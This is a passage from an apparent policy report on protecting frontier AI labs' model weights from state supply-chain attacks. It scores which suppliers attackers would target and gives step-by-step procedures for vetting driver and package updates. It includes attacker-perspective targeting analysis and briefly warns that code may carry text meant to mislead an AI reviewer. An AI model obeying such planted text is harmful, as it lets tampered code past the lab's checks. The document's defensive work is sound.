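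To make a simultaneous compromise less likely, a government would need different labs to use different suppliers. That would be much more intrusive, because it would mean telling companies which chips they may not buy when many can't get enough. Bradner's complaint about operating systems applies here too, because only a few companies make top accelerators, and TSMC manufactures most of their chips.

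Governments could instead make it easier to leave a supplier. Geer and colleagues also wanted Microsoft to publish the technical details that competitors needed to make compatible products. The equivalent for AI would be to support software that runs well on several kinds of chip. A lab that discovered a compromise could then move its work sooner, and different labs might choose different suppliers without being ordered to. NVIDIA's competitors would benefit from this policy, just as Microsoft's would have in 2003, so governments should check any security claims those companies make in support of it.

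A government that mainly fears the theft of one frontier model has less reason to promote supplier diversity for its own sake. It would probably get more protection for its money by helping each lab put a second, independent barrier around its weights.

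## Which shared suppliers would a state attack first?

If a state wants to stay inside several labs for years, defenders should probably worry most about basic Linux components, the large clouds and NVIDIA's GPU software. Build systems and cloud logins matter more if the state wants one model soon. Such a state might also ignore the suppliers and recruit a lab employee.

No intelligence agency publishes its priorities, so this ranking is a judgement from public information. It compares whole classes of supplier, not individual companies.

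### Seven criteria

Each class of supplier gets one to three points on each criterion. More points mean that the class is more attractive to an attacker.

| Criterion | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs reached | At least five of the six | Two to four | One, or unknown |
| Privilege | Control of whole machines | The rights of one job or build | Only the data the lab hands over |
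| Closeness to weights | Works where labs use unencrypted weights | Usually one step away | Normally outside |
| Ease of compromise | Outsiders have done it repeatedly | Outsiders have done it, or come close, at least once | No public case |
| Staying hidden | More than a year | Weeks or months | Hours or days |
| Durability, if nobody notices | Years | Until the lab changes version or replaces its secrets | Days or weeks |
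| Other targets | Governments, banks and most industries | Many technology companies | Mostly AI developers |

The last criterion can make a supplier more or less attractive to a state. A state is more likely to have already broken into a big cloud provider, for reasons unrelated to AI, than into a company that serves only AI labs. But it would also lose more if a lab caught it using that access, and the scores don't account for that potential loss.

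| Class of supplier | Labs reached | Privilege | Closeness | Ease | Staying hidden | Durability | Other targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base Linux components | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| Cloud control planes | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| GPU software and firmware | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| Code hosting and CI/CD | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
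| Schedulers | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Frameworks | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| Small developer packages | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| Outside data and testing firms | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

Differences of one or two points mean little. Adding the scores lets a strength make up for a serious weakness, which may not be realistic. But multiplying the scores instead gives the same order, except that clouds move ahead of GPU software and frameworks move ahead of small packages.

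### Why each class scores as it does

Linux ranks first because all six labs train on it and many of its components run as root on machines that hold weights. A cluster may also keep the same Linux release for years. The xz backdoor nearly got into such a release through one volunteer's project, but the attempt took more than two years and failed, so Linux scores 2 for ease of attack. Its total score may be too high for any single component, since labs run different versions and add different packages.

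No cloud serves more than four of the six labs. An intruder in a cloud's control plane can change machines and permissions, but clouds score 2 for closeness because it is harder to steal this way from a lab that rents bare metal and holds its own encryption keys. The durability score reflects Storm-0558's theft of a Microsoft key that dated from 2016 and still worked in 2023.

GPU software would match Linux on the first three criteria. Its weakest score is a 1 for ease, because nobody is publicly known to have altered an NVIDIA release. But Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network in 2022 and stole source code, so a 1 may be too low. Durability gets a 3 because outsiders can't inspect the firmware properly and a lab can't quickly move to other chips.

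Attackers have compromised build systems many times, including at Codecov, CircleCI and tj-actions, and stolen secrets remain usable until someone replaces them. But Google and Meta keep their private code on their own systems, and no lab has said whether its build system can log in to the machines that hold weights.

A scheduler can start programs on every machine in a cluster, though half the labs wrote their own. The attacks on Ray don't raise the schedulers' score for ease, because the attackers abused servers that users had left open and did not alter Ray itself. Frameworks handle the weights directly but have only the permissions of the job they run in, and the labs are split between PyTorch and JAX. Frameworks get a 2 for ease because two researchers took over some of PyTorch's build machines in 2023.

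Small packages are easy to poison and probably reach every lab, but the malicious versions are usually caught within hours, and most end up on laptops and build machines. A package that a framework loads during training would score 3 for closeness, raising the total to 16.

Outside data and testing firms come last because they rarely hold weights. The Mercor breach suggests they would rank much higher for a state that wanted to know what a lab is training its next model to do. A contractor with an administrator's login to a lab's cluster would also be a far more valuable target than these scores imply.

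### How the order changes with the aim

The next table counts only the criteria that matter for each aim. For quick theft from any one lab, it counts ease twice, and privilege, closeness and staying hidden once each. For lasting access, it counts everything except ease, because a patient state can take its time over a difficult target. For sabotage of several labs at once, it counts the number of labs twice, and privilege, closeness and ease once each.

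| Class of supplier | Quick theft (out of 15) | Lasting access (out of 18) | Sabotage (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base Linux components | 12 | 17 | 14 |
| Cloud control planes | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| GPU software and firmware | 10 | 16 | 13 |
| Code hosting and CI/CD | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| Schedulers | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| Frameworks | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Small developer packages | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Outside data and testing firms | 10 | 8 | 9 |

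The scores for quick theft are too close to rank the suppliers with much confidence, and they don't account for speed. A poisoned Linux component might take months to reach a training cluster, while a stolen login can work the same day, so build systems and clouds should probably rank above Linux for quick theft.

Ranking suppliers by the lasting access they would give a state produces the clearest order, with Linux, GPU software and clouds at the top. These are also the hardest suppliers for a lab to replace.

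The sabotage column mostly covers crude sabotage, such as crashing machines. Small packages rate highly in it because they reach so many computers, but wiping laptops and build machines would delay a lab without destroying its models. Frameworks and the lab's own build system would be better targets for an attacker who wanted to make a model slightly worse.

Sabotage may become a more common aim. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, argues in the talk *Security* that the incentive for sabotage rises steeply once rival countries' models are about equally good and AI does much of the research. A lab that loses a few weeks at that point might never catch up. A country with equally good models would also have less reason to steal one. Defenders who find this convincing should give the last column more weight.

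### What can different attackers manage?

RAND's attacker classes help show which suppliers each kind of attacker could reach. *Securing AI Model Weights* gives expert scores for each class on 38 kinds of attack. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success, and a 5 means more than 80%.

| Route | Amateur (OC1) | Lone professional (OC2) | Criminal group or insider (OC3) | Routine state operation (OC4) | Top-priority state operation (OC5) |
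|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside code built into its software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Deliberate compromise of machine-learning suppliers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors that hold or can see company data | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
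| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker didn't steal them. RAND also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic, widely available security. Frontier labs are probably better protected, so the percentages are likely too high for them.

The table is good evidence that criminal groups as well as states can carry out supply-chain attacks. It is much less useful for predicting which supplier a top state would choose, because nearly every route scores 5 in the column for top states, and a GPU driver and an office chat program are in the same row.

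The ease scores suggest that an attacker's choice of target would depend on its resources. A criminal group, or a state with modest skills, would mostly be limited to build systems, small packages and outside firms. A routine state operation could also target cloud logins and open-source projects, including parts of Linux. Compromising GPU software probably requires OC5 resources, unless the state already has access from an earlier operation.

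RAND scored vendors on whether a breach would bring the attacker closer to the weights, and breaking into a data-labelling company usually would not. Its low scores for vendors are therefore consistent with the 3 that outside firms get for ease here.

The ranking also depends on which state is attacking. RAND notes that governments can compel suppliers by law or make secret agreements with them. Most of the suppliers in this ranking are American, so the US government might not need to break into any of them to attack DeepSeek. China would normally have to break in to use the same suppliers against OpenAI or Anthropic.

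The experts disagreed a lot about supply-chain attacks and human spying, and more about what states can do than about amateurs. Scores also differ between studies. In 2024 RAND gave amateurs a 1 for poisoning outside code, but the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted in 2025 thought even amateurs could do it. This may be partly because the later study was about research know-how, which a single infected laptop can expose, and because it built its five-point scores from yes-or-no answers.

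### What have states done so far?

North Korea's attacks on open-source packages form the clearest pattern. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (2026) attributes the compromise of four npm packages, with medium confidence, to one group, which many security companies call Sapphire Sleet. The packages were typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk that September, and Axios in March 2026. AWS bases the attribution on similar methods, reused code and the servers that controlled the malware.

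Few people downloaded typo-crypto, and AWS thinks the group was practising. In the later attacks, the group deceived a trusted maintainer of each package and then published a malicious update. The debug and chalk attack affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours, according to Wiz figures that AWS quotes. Microsoft blames the same group for an attack on packages from Mastra, which makes tools for building AI agents, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Links Mastra AI npm Supply Chain Attack*.

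These attacks support the high scores that small packages get for reach and ease. They are weaker evidence that North Korea would use the same route to steal a model, because AWS believes the group wants money. A thief looking for cryptocurrency benefits from reaching thousands of victims, even if the access lasts only a few hours. North Korea doesn't seem to have chosen small packages for lack of resources, since RAND cites a 2015 estimate that it was putting the equivalent of $400 million to $800 million into cyber operations.

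AWS has also seen attackers become more patient. Some maintain a useful package for weeks or months before they misuse it, and some write malware that stays inactive if it detects a test environment. If this became normal, small packages would score 2 on both staying hidden and durability, raising their total from 14 to 16.

Other states have mostly chosen suppliers with more privileged access. Russia reached its targets through SolarWinds, and Storm-0558 reached its targets through Microsoft's identity system. RAND lists several older cases. A group based in China used a login stolen from a subcontractor to reach tens of millions of background-check records at the US government's personnel office. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and read other governments' messages for decades.

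States have also tampered with equipment on its way to a customer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reports that the US National Security Agency intercepted network devices bound for Syria's state telecoms company and put malware on them. Hardware tampering could reach the same machines as malicious GPU firmware, though it is not among the eight classes.

This record fits the high ranking of clouds and Linux fairly well, if a state was behind the xz backdoor. It includes no attack through GPU software releases, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top state operations they knew about had never become public. Noisy attacks on software packages are probably overrepresented among publicly known attacks.

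### Why not just recruit an insider?

A state could steal from a lab more directly than by breaking into a supplier. It could trick an employee into giving up a login, or pay someone who already has access. This might cost less, and it would not risk exposing a supplier compromise that also gives the state access to governments and banks.

Recruiting an employee is also less dangerous for the state than it sounds. RAND points out that recruiters don't have to reveal whom they work for or what they want. For example, a recruiter can falsely tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that the plan will slow it down. An employee who refuses and reports the approach may therefore not know which country was behind it.

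Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists people among the most common ways into AI companies. Participants in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' workshop consistently rated human spying the most important threat. Thiergart gives the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 confidential documents about chip design. Thiergart also considers US security clearances too slow for the AI industry, so labs can't simply copy the government's way of vetting staff.

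But this evidence is mostly about know-how, which is far easier to carry out of a building than a model's weights. If two people have to approve access to the weights and the lab limits outgoing traffic, one recruit may not be enough to steal them.

Insiders are also less useful for the other aims. Sabotaging five labs in the same week would take at least one willing person with the right access in each. Employees change jobs or back out, and RAND's experts gave even a routine state operation only about a 50% chance of getting an agent hired. A backdoor in a shared component avoids these problems, though somebody may find it.

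A state can target both people and suppliers. The group behind the Axios attack has also taken part in North Korea's remote IT worker schemes, according to SC Media's *Amazon attributes axios, debug, chalk NPM attacks to DPRK's Sapphire Sleet*. In these schemes, North Koreans take remote jobs abroad to earn money for the government. Supplier attacks often begin with a person. Attackers deceived maintainers of Axios, debug and chalk, and infected an engineer's laptop at CircleCI.

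The objection therefore seems right about stealing know-how and probably right about quick theft from a single lab. It is much less convincing about lasting access to several labs or sabotaging them all at once. A lab that isn't sure whether it faces a dishonest employee or a poisoned component can start with defences that hinder both, such as narrow permissions, a second person's approval and limits on outgoing traffic.

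### Which scores are guesses?

The scores for staying hidden are the weakest. Seven of the eight classes get a 2, mainly because the known cases went unnoticed for weeks or months. That sample excludes undiscovered attacks, so the best operations could stay hidden for years.

The ease scores are uncertain where they rely on the lack of a public case, as those for GPU software and schedulers do. An independent review of how NVIDIA builds and signs its software could support the score of 1 for GPU software or show that it is too low. If investigators found a single malicious driver release, GPU software would rise to 18 points, one behind Linux.

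The closeness scores for clouds, build systems and small packages are partly guesses because they depend on how each lab has arranged its systems. A build system should score 3 if it can install software on machines that hold weights, but 1 would be fairer if it has no connection to those machines and the lab separately checks everything it brings in. Each lab can check its own arrangement, so it should replace these scores with its own before deciding what to spend.

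Better maps of the supply chain would help estimate how many labs an attack on a given supplier could reach. Nevo wants the US Commerce Department to trace AI hardware and software from production to use, including open-source components, and to identify parts that only one supplier makes. Such a map could show whether any single Linux package, even an obscure one, runs on every lab's training machines. Spies could also use the map to choose targets, so the government would have good reason to keep the details secret.

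Realistic tests would be better evidence than another round of expert opinion on how easy an attack is and how likely it is to be discovered. Nevo proposes that US intelligence and military hackers attack important AI systems every quarter, using unknown flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' logins. If these teams usually got in by fooling an employee and almost never needed a supplier, that would strongly support the objection that states have easier routes than attacking suppliers. But the tests would provide little evidence about operations as long as the xz backdoor, which took almost three years.

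The ranking would also change if labs ran their models differently. RAND's 2026 design for secure inference centres uses fixed software and data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. Dormant code in such a centre would have trouble receiving instructions or sending out weights. Durable access through clouds or Linux would then be less useful to a thief, and the software and hardware installed when the centre was built would matter most.

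## How can a lab take vendor updates safely?

A lab can take vendor updates more safely by checking each one outside the cluster and limiting what a bad one could do inside. Refusing updates would leave flaws unfixed, and installing them unchecked would let every vendor's release system put code on the lab's machines. The checks are good at catching a stolen account or an altered download, but much weaker against malicious code that got in before the vendor signed the release.

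### One driver update, step by step

Suppose NVIDIA releases a new GPU driver, and a lab wants to install it on an isolated cluster that holds its best model. No lab seems to have published its full procedure for this, so the steps below combine recommendations from security standards with common practice on isolated networks.

1. A machine on a quarantine network, which has no connection to the cluster, downloads the driver. If the file attacks the machine that opens it, the lab loses only a computer it can wipe. Quarantine finds nothing by itself, but gives the later checks time to work.

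2. Staff check NVIDIA's signature and compare the file's hash with one from a separate source, such as another customer. This catches a file that somebody altered on a download server or on its way to the lab. It misses anything that happened before NVIDIA signed the file.

3. Scanners look for known malware, and engineers compare the driver with the last version they accepted. They can read every changed line in the open-source kernel part. In the closed parts they can only look for oddities, such as a new network address, and a careful attacker will avoid leaving any. Thiergart and colleagues warn that code may also contain text designed to mislead an AI model that reviews it, so an AI reviewer's approval shouldn't be enough.

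4. The driver waits for a set period, the cool-down, while other customers install it and security companies examine it. This catches problems that show up quickly on other people's machines. It misses a backdoor that nobody finds in time, or a special version that an attacker sends to only one customer.

5. The lab runs ordinary jobs with the new driver on test machines that hold no weights. Engineers watch for crashes, wrong results and attempts to contact outside addresses. They can also set the clock forward, which may wake code that is waiting for a date. Code that waits for a real model, or for a secret command like the xz backdoor's, would stay quiet.

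6. The lab releases the driver in stages, starting with clusters that hold older models. If a bad driver gives each machine a 1% chance of crashing per day, ten machines have only a 26% chance of showing the problem within three days, while a hundred have a 95% chance. Some machines will crash anyway, since hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Staging limits the damage from faults, but hidden code can wait until the last stage is over.

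7. Staff copy the approved file into the isolated cluster through a one-way link and check its hash again on the other side. A malicious driver can't send weights back through that link, though it can still sabotage a training run. The lab also has to make sure that there is no forgotten way out. For SL4, RAND suggests keeping a program inside that constantly tries to reach the internet, to test whether the isolation holds.

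8. Before a machine may load weights, it has to produce an attestation of the firmware and software it is running. The computer that checks the attestation has to be inside the cluster too, because the link is one-way. This step finds machines that missed the update or run something altered. If NVIDIA's own release is malicious, every machine will correctly report that it runs the approved version.

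9. The lab keeps the old driver and practises going back to it. That is enough if the new one is merely faulty. If it was malicious, staff also have to wipe the machines and replace every key and login they held, because the attacker may have copied them. Some firmware refuses to return to an older version, which stops attackers from bringing back old flaws but also makes recovery harder.

Settings and data files need to go through the same steps as programs, since the file that crashed CrowdStrike customers' computers contained only settings. A lab therefore has to find out everything each product downloads automatically, then block those downloads or redirect them to the quarantine network.

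### Making sure every machine gets the checked file

All this work is wasted if a machine later installs a different file under the same name. Pinning prevents this by making the machine accept a component only if its hash matches a fixed value. Developers also have to pin the packages that the component brings in, so they usually keep a lock file that lists the hash of every direct and indirect package.

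An offline mirror is the lab's own store of approved packages. The lab's machines install from the mirror and can't reach public package repositories, so a malicious package that appears on PyPI in the morning can't get into a build that afternoon. A mirror would have blocked the 2022 attack on PyTorch's test version. But a mirror that automatically copies every new release will copy malicious ones too.

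Somebody has to approve what goes into the mirror. The typical AI system described earlier used 11,508 packages. If each had four updates a year, the lab would have to consider about 126 updates a day. It could skip many of these and automate most of the checking, but removing packages it doesn't need would probably help more.

A mirror also needs a safe way to tell machines what it has approved. The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for update systems that can survive the theft of some of their keys. It uses four kinds of signed file:

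- The root file lists the valid keys. Its own signing keys normally stay offline.
- The targets file lists the approved updates and their hashes.
- The snapshot file records which versions of these lists belong together, so an attacker can't mix old and new ones.
- The timestamp file expires quickly. A machine that stops receiving fresh ones can tell that something is wrong, even if an attacker is hiding newer updates from it.

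The Update Framework (TUF) can require several signatures on the important files. Suppose three people each hold a key, any two of them must sign, and each key has a 1% chance per year of being stolen. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least two keys are stolen in a year is about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a system with one key. The benefit is smaller if all three people keep their keys on the same kind of laptop, because the risks are then not independent.

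A lab can use TUF for its own mirror even if its vendors don't. Machines then reject any list older than the last one they received, but the lab can still return to an old driver by signing a new list that includes it. TUF would not have stopped the xz backdoor, because Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases.

### What does valid provenance prove?

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public framework for grading how far a customer can trust a provenance record. It grew out of Google's internal practice.

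| SLSA build level | What the producer has to do | What this helps against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish a record of how it built the software | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong source; the record is easy to forge |
| 2 | Build on a hosted service that signs the record | Changes made after the build |
| 3 | Also keep builds apart from each other, and the signing key away from the build scripts | Forged records, and interference from other builds |

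An accurate provenance record doesn't make software harmless, as TanStack's malicious packages showed. Adventures in Nodeland, a programming blog, argues that signed provenance would have attached the real maintainer's identity to the malicious Axios release, because the attacker was acting as the maintainer.

Provenance can still stop simpler attacks. In March 2026, attackers uploaded versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. If LiteLLM had normally published provenance, a customer that required it would have rejected those versions.

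A high SLSA level can also give a false impression of the whole product. RAND points out that the levels don't cover dependencies, so a Level 3 program may contain packages with no provenance. It calls SLSA a benefit "but far from a guarantee", partly because a provider can put malicious code in the source. SLSA has since added levels for how a project manages its source code, though a trusted maintainer like Jia Tan could probably meet those too.

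With reproducible builds, several people compile the same source separately and should get identical files. If the vendor's file differs, somebody may have tampered with the vendor's build machine, as happened at SolarWinds. Developers first have to remove harmless differences, such as build timestamps, which can take a lot of work. Outsiders also need the source code, so they can't check most commercial software this way.

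### Would a seven-day wait have helped?

The next table compares a seven-day cool-down with how long it took people to notice some of the best-known compromises, assuming the lab would otherwise have installed the malicious version on the day it was released.

| Compromise | Time to discovery or removal | Would seven days have been enough? | What else could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 40 minutes | Yes | A provenance check, if the project had published provenance |
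| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Under two hours | Yes | A pinned older version |
| Axios, March 2026 | Hours | Yes | A pinned older version |
| tj-actions, March 2025 | Less than a day | Probably not, because the attacker changed old versions | A fixed hash |
| PyTorch test version, December 2022 | About five days | Yes, narrowly | An approved mirror |
| xz, 2024 | 34 days | No | Building from the public repository |
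| Codecov, 2021 | 60 days | No | Checking the script's hash |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | More than eight months | No | A reproducible build, if outsiders had had the source |

Waiting seven days before installing an update would have been more than enough to avoid the smash-and-grab attacks of 2026, and even one day would have stopped most of them. Five weeks would have been just enough to avoid the xz backdoor. Avoiding SolarWinds' malicious update would have meant waiting from spring until winter, which is not a sensible delay for security fixes.

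The table probably overstates how well cool-downs work, because it includes only attacks that somebody found. An attacker who knows that labs wait seven days can also write code that stays inactive for eight. A cool-down is therefore a weak defence against a state, though it is a good one against criminals in a hurry.

A cool-down also depends on other people examining the update during the wait. If every customer waited a week, no early users would notice a slow login, though security companies would still scan new packages in public libraries. A GPU driver has plenty of early users, but few of them can inspect its closed-source parts, so the wait is more likely to expose crashes than a backdoor.

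If an attacker sends a special version of an update to only one lab, other labs' experience with the update won't reveal the problem. Labs could protect themselves with little effort by comparing the hashes of the drivers they receive. A vendor could make this easier by publishing the hashes in a transparency log, a public list that it can add to but can't secretly delete from. Labs would then install only files whose hashes are on the list, so an attacker couldn't get a lab to install a unique file without its hash appearing there.

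### When waiting is the bigger risk

Attackers can also use a security fix to find the flaw it repairs, by comparing the old version with the new one, and then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Mandiant, Google's security company, found that attackers took an average of five days to start exploiting newly fixed flaws in 2023, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. That average has probably fallen further, because AI models have become very good at finding flaws.

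RAND's deadlines leave little time for a cool-down. At SL2, a lab has seven days to install security updates on staff devices and 21 days on production systems. At SL3, the limits for critical updates are two days and seven days, and they apply to firmware too. A seven-day wait would miss the SL3 deadline for staff devices and use up all the time allowed for production systems, leaving none for a staged release.

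Whether to wait depends on how easily an attacker could use the flaw. Suppose that one release in 1,000 is malicious, and that a seven-day wait would expose 80% of the malicious ones. Waiting then prevents a compromise in 0.08% of releases. But if attackers have a chance h per day of exploiting the unfixed flaw, the wait also adds a risk of about 7h. The two risks are equal when:

7h = 0.001 × 0.8, so h ≈ 0.00011

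That is about 1 in 9,000 per day, though the inputs are made up. A server on the open internet with a flaw that criminals are already exploiting is probably far above this threshold and needs the fix immediately. A driver flaw on an isolated cluster may be below it, because the attacker must already be able to run code there. The calculation treats both kinds of compromise as equally harmful, but a malicious driver could reach every machine in the cluster, which is a further reason to wait.

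### A fast lane for urgent fixes

A lab that uses a cool-down before installing updates also needs a faster procedure for patching flaws that attackers are already exploiting or could soon exploit. It should write this procedure in advance, because people under pressure tend to skip checks.

A lab shouldn't fast-track an update on the vendor's word alone. An attacker who controls a vendor's release system would naturally describe the malicious version as a critical security fix, and Jia Tan passed off a change to the xz backdoor as a fix for errors the backdoor had caused. The lab should look for independent evidence, such as a government warning, an outside researcher's report or its own engineers reproducing the flaw.

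A lab can often reduce the danger from a flaw before it installs the vendor's update. For example, administrators could block one of the Container Toolkit flaws by turning off a helper program. A lab can also cut a vulnerable service off from the network or stop accepting jobs from less trusted users. These steps give the lab more time before it has to install the update, and they don't bring in new code.

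If the lab still needs the fix quickly, it should shorten the wait and keep the other checks. Checking a signature and a hash takes minutes, and a basic test takes a few hours. A small patch to the version already in use is easier to review than a new release with hundreds of unrelated changes. The lab should install the patch first on the machines that outsiders can reach, and last on those that hold the best weights.

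Two people should approve each urgent update that skips the longer review, and the exception should expire automatically. After installing the update, the lab can carry out that review while it still has the old version to return to.

### What do the security standards require?

RAND's sample designs become much stricter about suppliers as the security level rises. Each level includes the requirements of those below it.

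| Level | Main requirements for software and suppliers |
|---|---|
| SL3 | An inventory of all software; frequent comparison of running software with a protected master copy; security as good as the lab's own at any supplier that could access sensitive material |
| SL4 | Only approved applications on devices with access to weights; SLSA Level 3 for all software; at least 24 hours for colleagues to review changes to the code that gives access to weights |
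| SL5 | All software built by the lab, or developed or recommended by an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community |

The SL3 comparison with a master copy finds machines that somebody has changed, but it can't detect a master copy that was malicious from the start. The 24-hour delay at SL4 applies to the lab's own code. It stops an intruder with several employees' logins from proposing and approving a malicious change overnight.

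Even SL4 would be hard to combine with how labs work today. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they have so many dependencies, and that securing or replacing them would take a very large effort. A lab that wanted to keep PyTorch would probably have to cut it down to the parts the lab uses. At SL5, staff are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault, so the lab would sometimes have to accept its model being offline.

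In their 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues apply the strictest rules only to machines with direct access to weights. These machines run only software that the lab has tested and signed, and nobody may write and run code on them interactively. Researchers and AI agents can experiment more freely on a separate part of the isolated network. This seems more practical than applying SL5 rules to every laptop, but someone still has to decide when experimental code is ready for the restricted machines.

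The draft also requires all outside data to go first to a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems. Automated tools screen the data there, and people review what the tools flag. The lab records which version of each tool screened which data, so that it can scan the data again when the tools improve. A lab could usefully do the same for software, since an updated scanner may detect a malicious package that an earlier version missed months before.

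Thiergart and colleagues want contracts to pass security requirements on to subcontractors, and want labs to investigate suppliers four or five steps away. Such an investigation might have revealed Mercor's dependence on LiteLLM, though perhaps not LiteLLM's dependence on Trivy. The draft doesn't mention SLSA, TUF or cool-downs, perhaps because it concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, whereas a lab can set up a cool-down in an afternoon.

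RAND's 2026 design for secure inference centres avoids much of the problem by keeping the software fixed. It also calls for few features, which leaves less to update, and for mathematical proofs that the connections between separate parts of the system work as intended. But a flaw in the original software remains until the operator replaces it. That risk is more acceptable in a building with few connections than in an ordinary cloud.

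The US standards institute's draft, by Guo and Tomlinson, concentrates on the computing environment and leaves supply chains and staff to a related project. But it does discuss threats from suppliers and altered firmware, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. The draft's suggested protections include confidential computing and a hardware root of trust, a part of the chip that checks software before it starts. The draft is voluntary, but the law firm notes that government contracts have made earlier standards from the institute compulsory. Contracts could make this one compulsory for data-centre operators too.

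### What do the labs say they do?

OpenAI has been the most specific, because it had to explain two incidents. It introduced a minimum package age and provenance checks, and says it has also better protected the credentials in its build systems. The TanStack malware reached two devices that didn't have the new settings yet, so a lab that adopts a minimum package age needs a way to find such devices or block them from downloading packages.

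Google has described an internal system, Binary Authorization for Borg, that checks whether software has gone through review and an approved build before it runs in production. This is probably the most mature system of its kind at any company with a frontier lab, but it works best for code that Google writes and builds itself.

OpenAI's two accounts cover packages, laptops and build systems, but not how it brings GPU drivers or firmware into the machines that hold GPT's weights. Secrecy is reasonable here, since details would help an attacker, but outsiders can't assume that the labs follow anything like the nine steps above. Current best practice at frontier labs doesn't reach SL5, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a project page from the group behind the draft standard.

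### Why closed drivers and firmware are the hardest case

A lab can rebuild PyTorch and the open-source kernel modules of NVIDIA's driver from source, but not the closed libraries or the GPU firmware. Much of that firmware comes in the driver package, and the GPU loads it when the driver starts, so a driver update usually updates the firmware too.

Engineers can compare two versions of a closed-source program, but even a small change in the source code may move thousands of instructions in the compiled file. AI models may make this analysis much faster, but they would still have to tell a backdoor from an ordinary mistake.

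Signature checks still leave a lab dependent on the manufacturer. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This is a good defence against an intruder who controls the host, but it also stops a lab from replacing suspicious firmware with its own. Attestation depends on the manufacturer too, because NVIDIA publishes the values that a correct GPU should report. An attacker who controlled NVIDIA's release system might be able to change the firmware and the published values together.

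RAND wants labs at SL4 to audit the source code behind all their hardware. In 2024, it called GPUs and network cards "a particularly large gap". Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, for example, memory isolation and code checking still depend on a protected environment in the server's main processor.

A large customer could also ask NVIDIA to let outside experts read the firmware's source code and watch the company build it, then give labs the hash of the result. NVIDIA could build each release at two separate sites and compare the files, which would make it harder for an intruder at one site to alter a release unnoticed. Future chips could require a second signature from the machine's owner, so that an attacker couldn't install new firmware with stolen NVIDIA keys alone. Labs have to ask for such features early, because chip designers need years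 to add them.

Until then, a lab has to plan for a malicious driver that passes every check. Limits on outgoing data are the best protection against theft. RAND's SL5 design lets at most 50 gigabytes a month leave the isolated network, so an attacker would need more than three years to extract a two-terabyte model, even with complete control of the GPUs. Compression could shorten that considerably, but probably not to a few days.

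Those limits don't prevent sabotage. A lab could check for it by keeping some machines on the old driver, repeating a short part of a training run on them from the same checkpoint, and comparing the results. Small differences are normal after an update, because new libraries may do the arithmetic in a different order. A large or repeated difference would be a reason to stop the release, though this test would miss malicious code that was already in the old driver.
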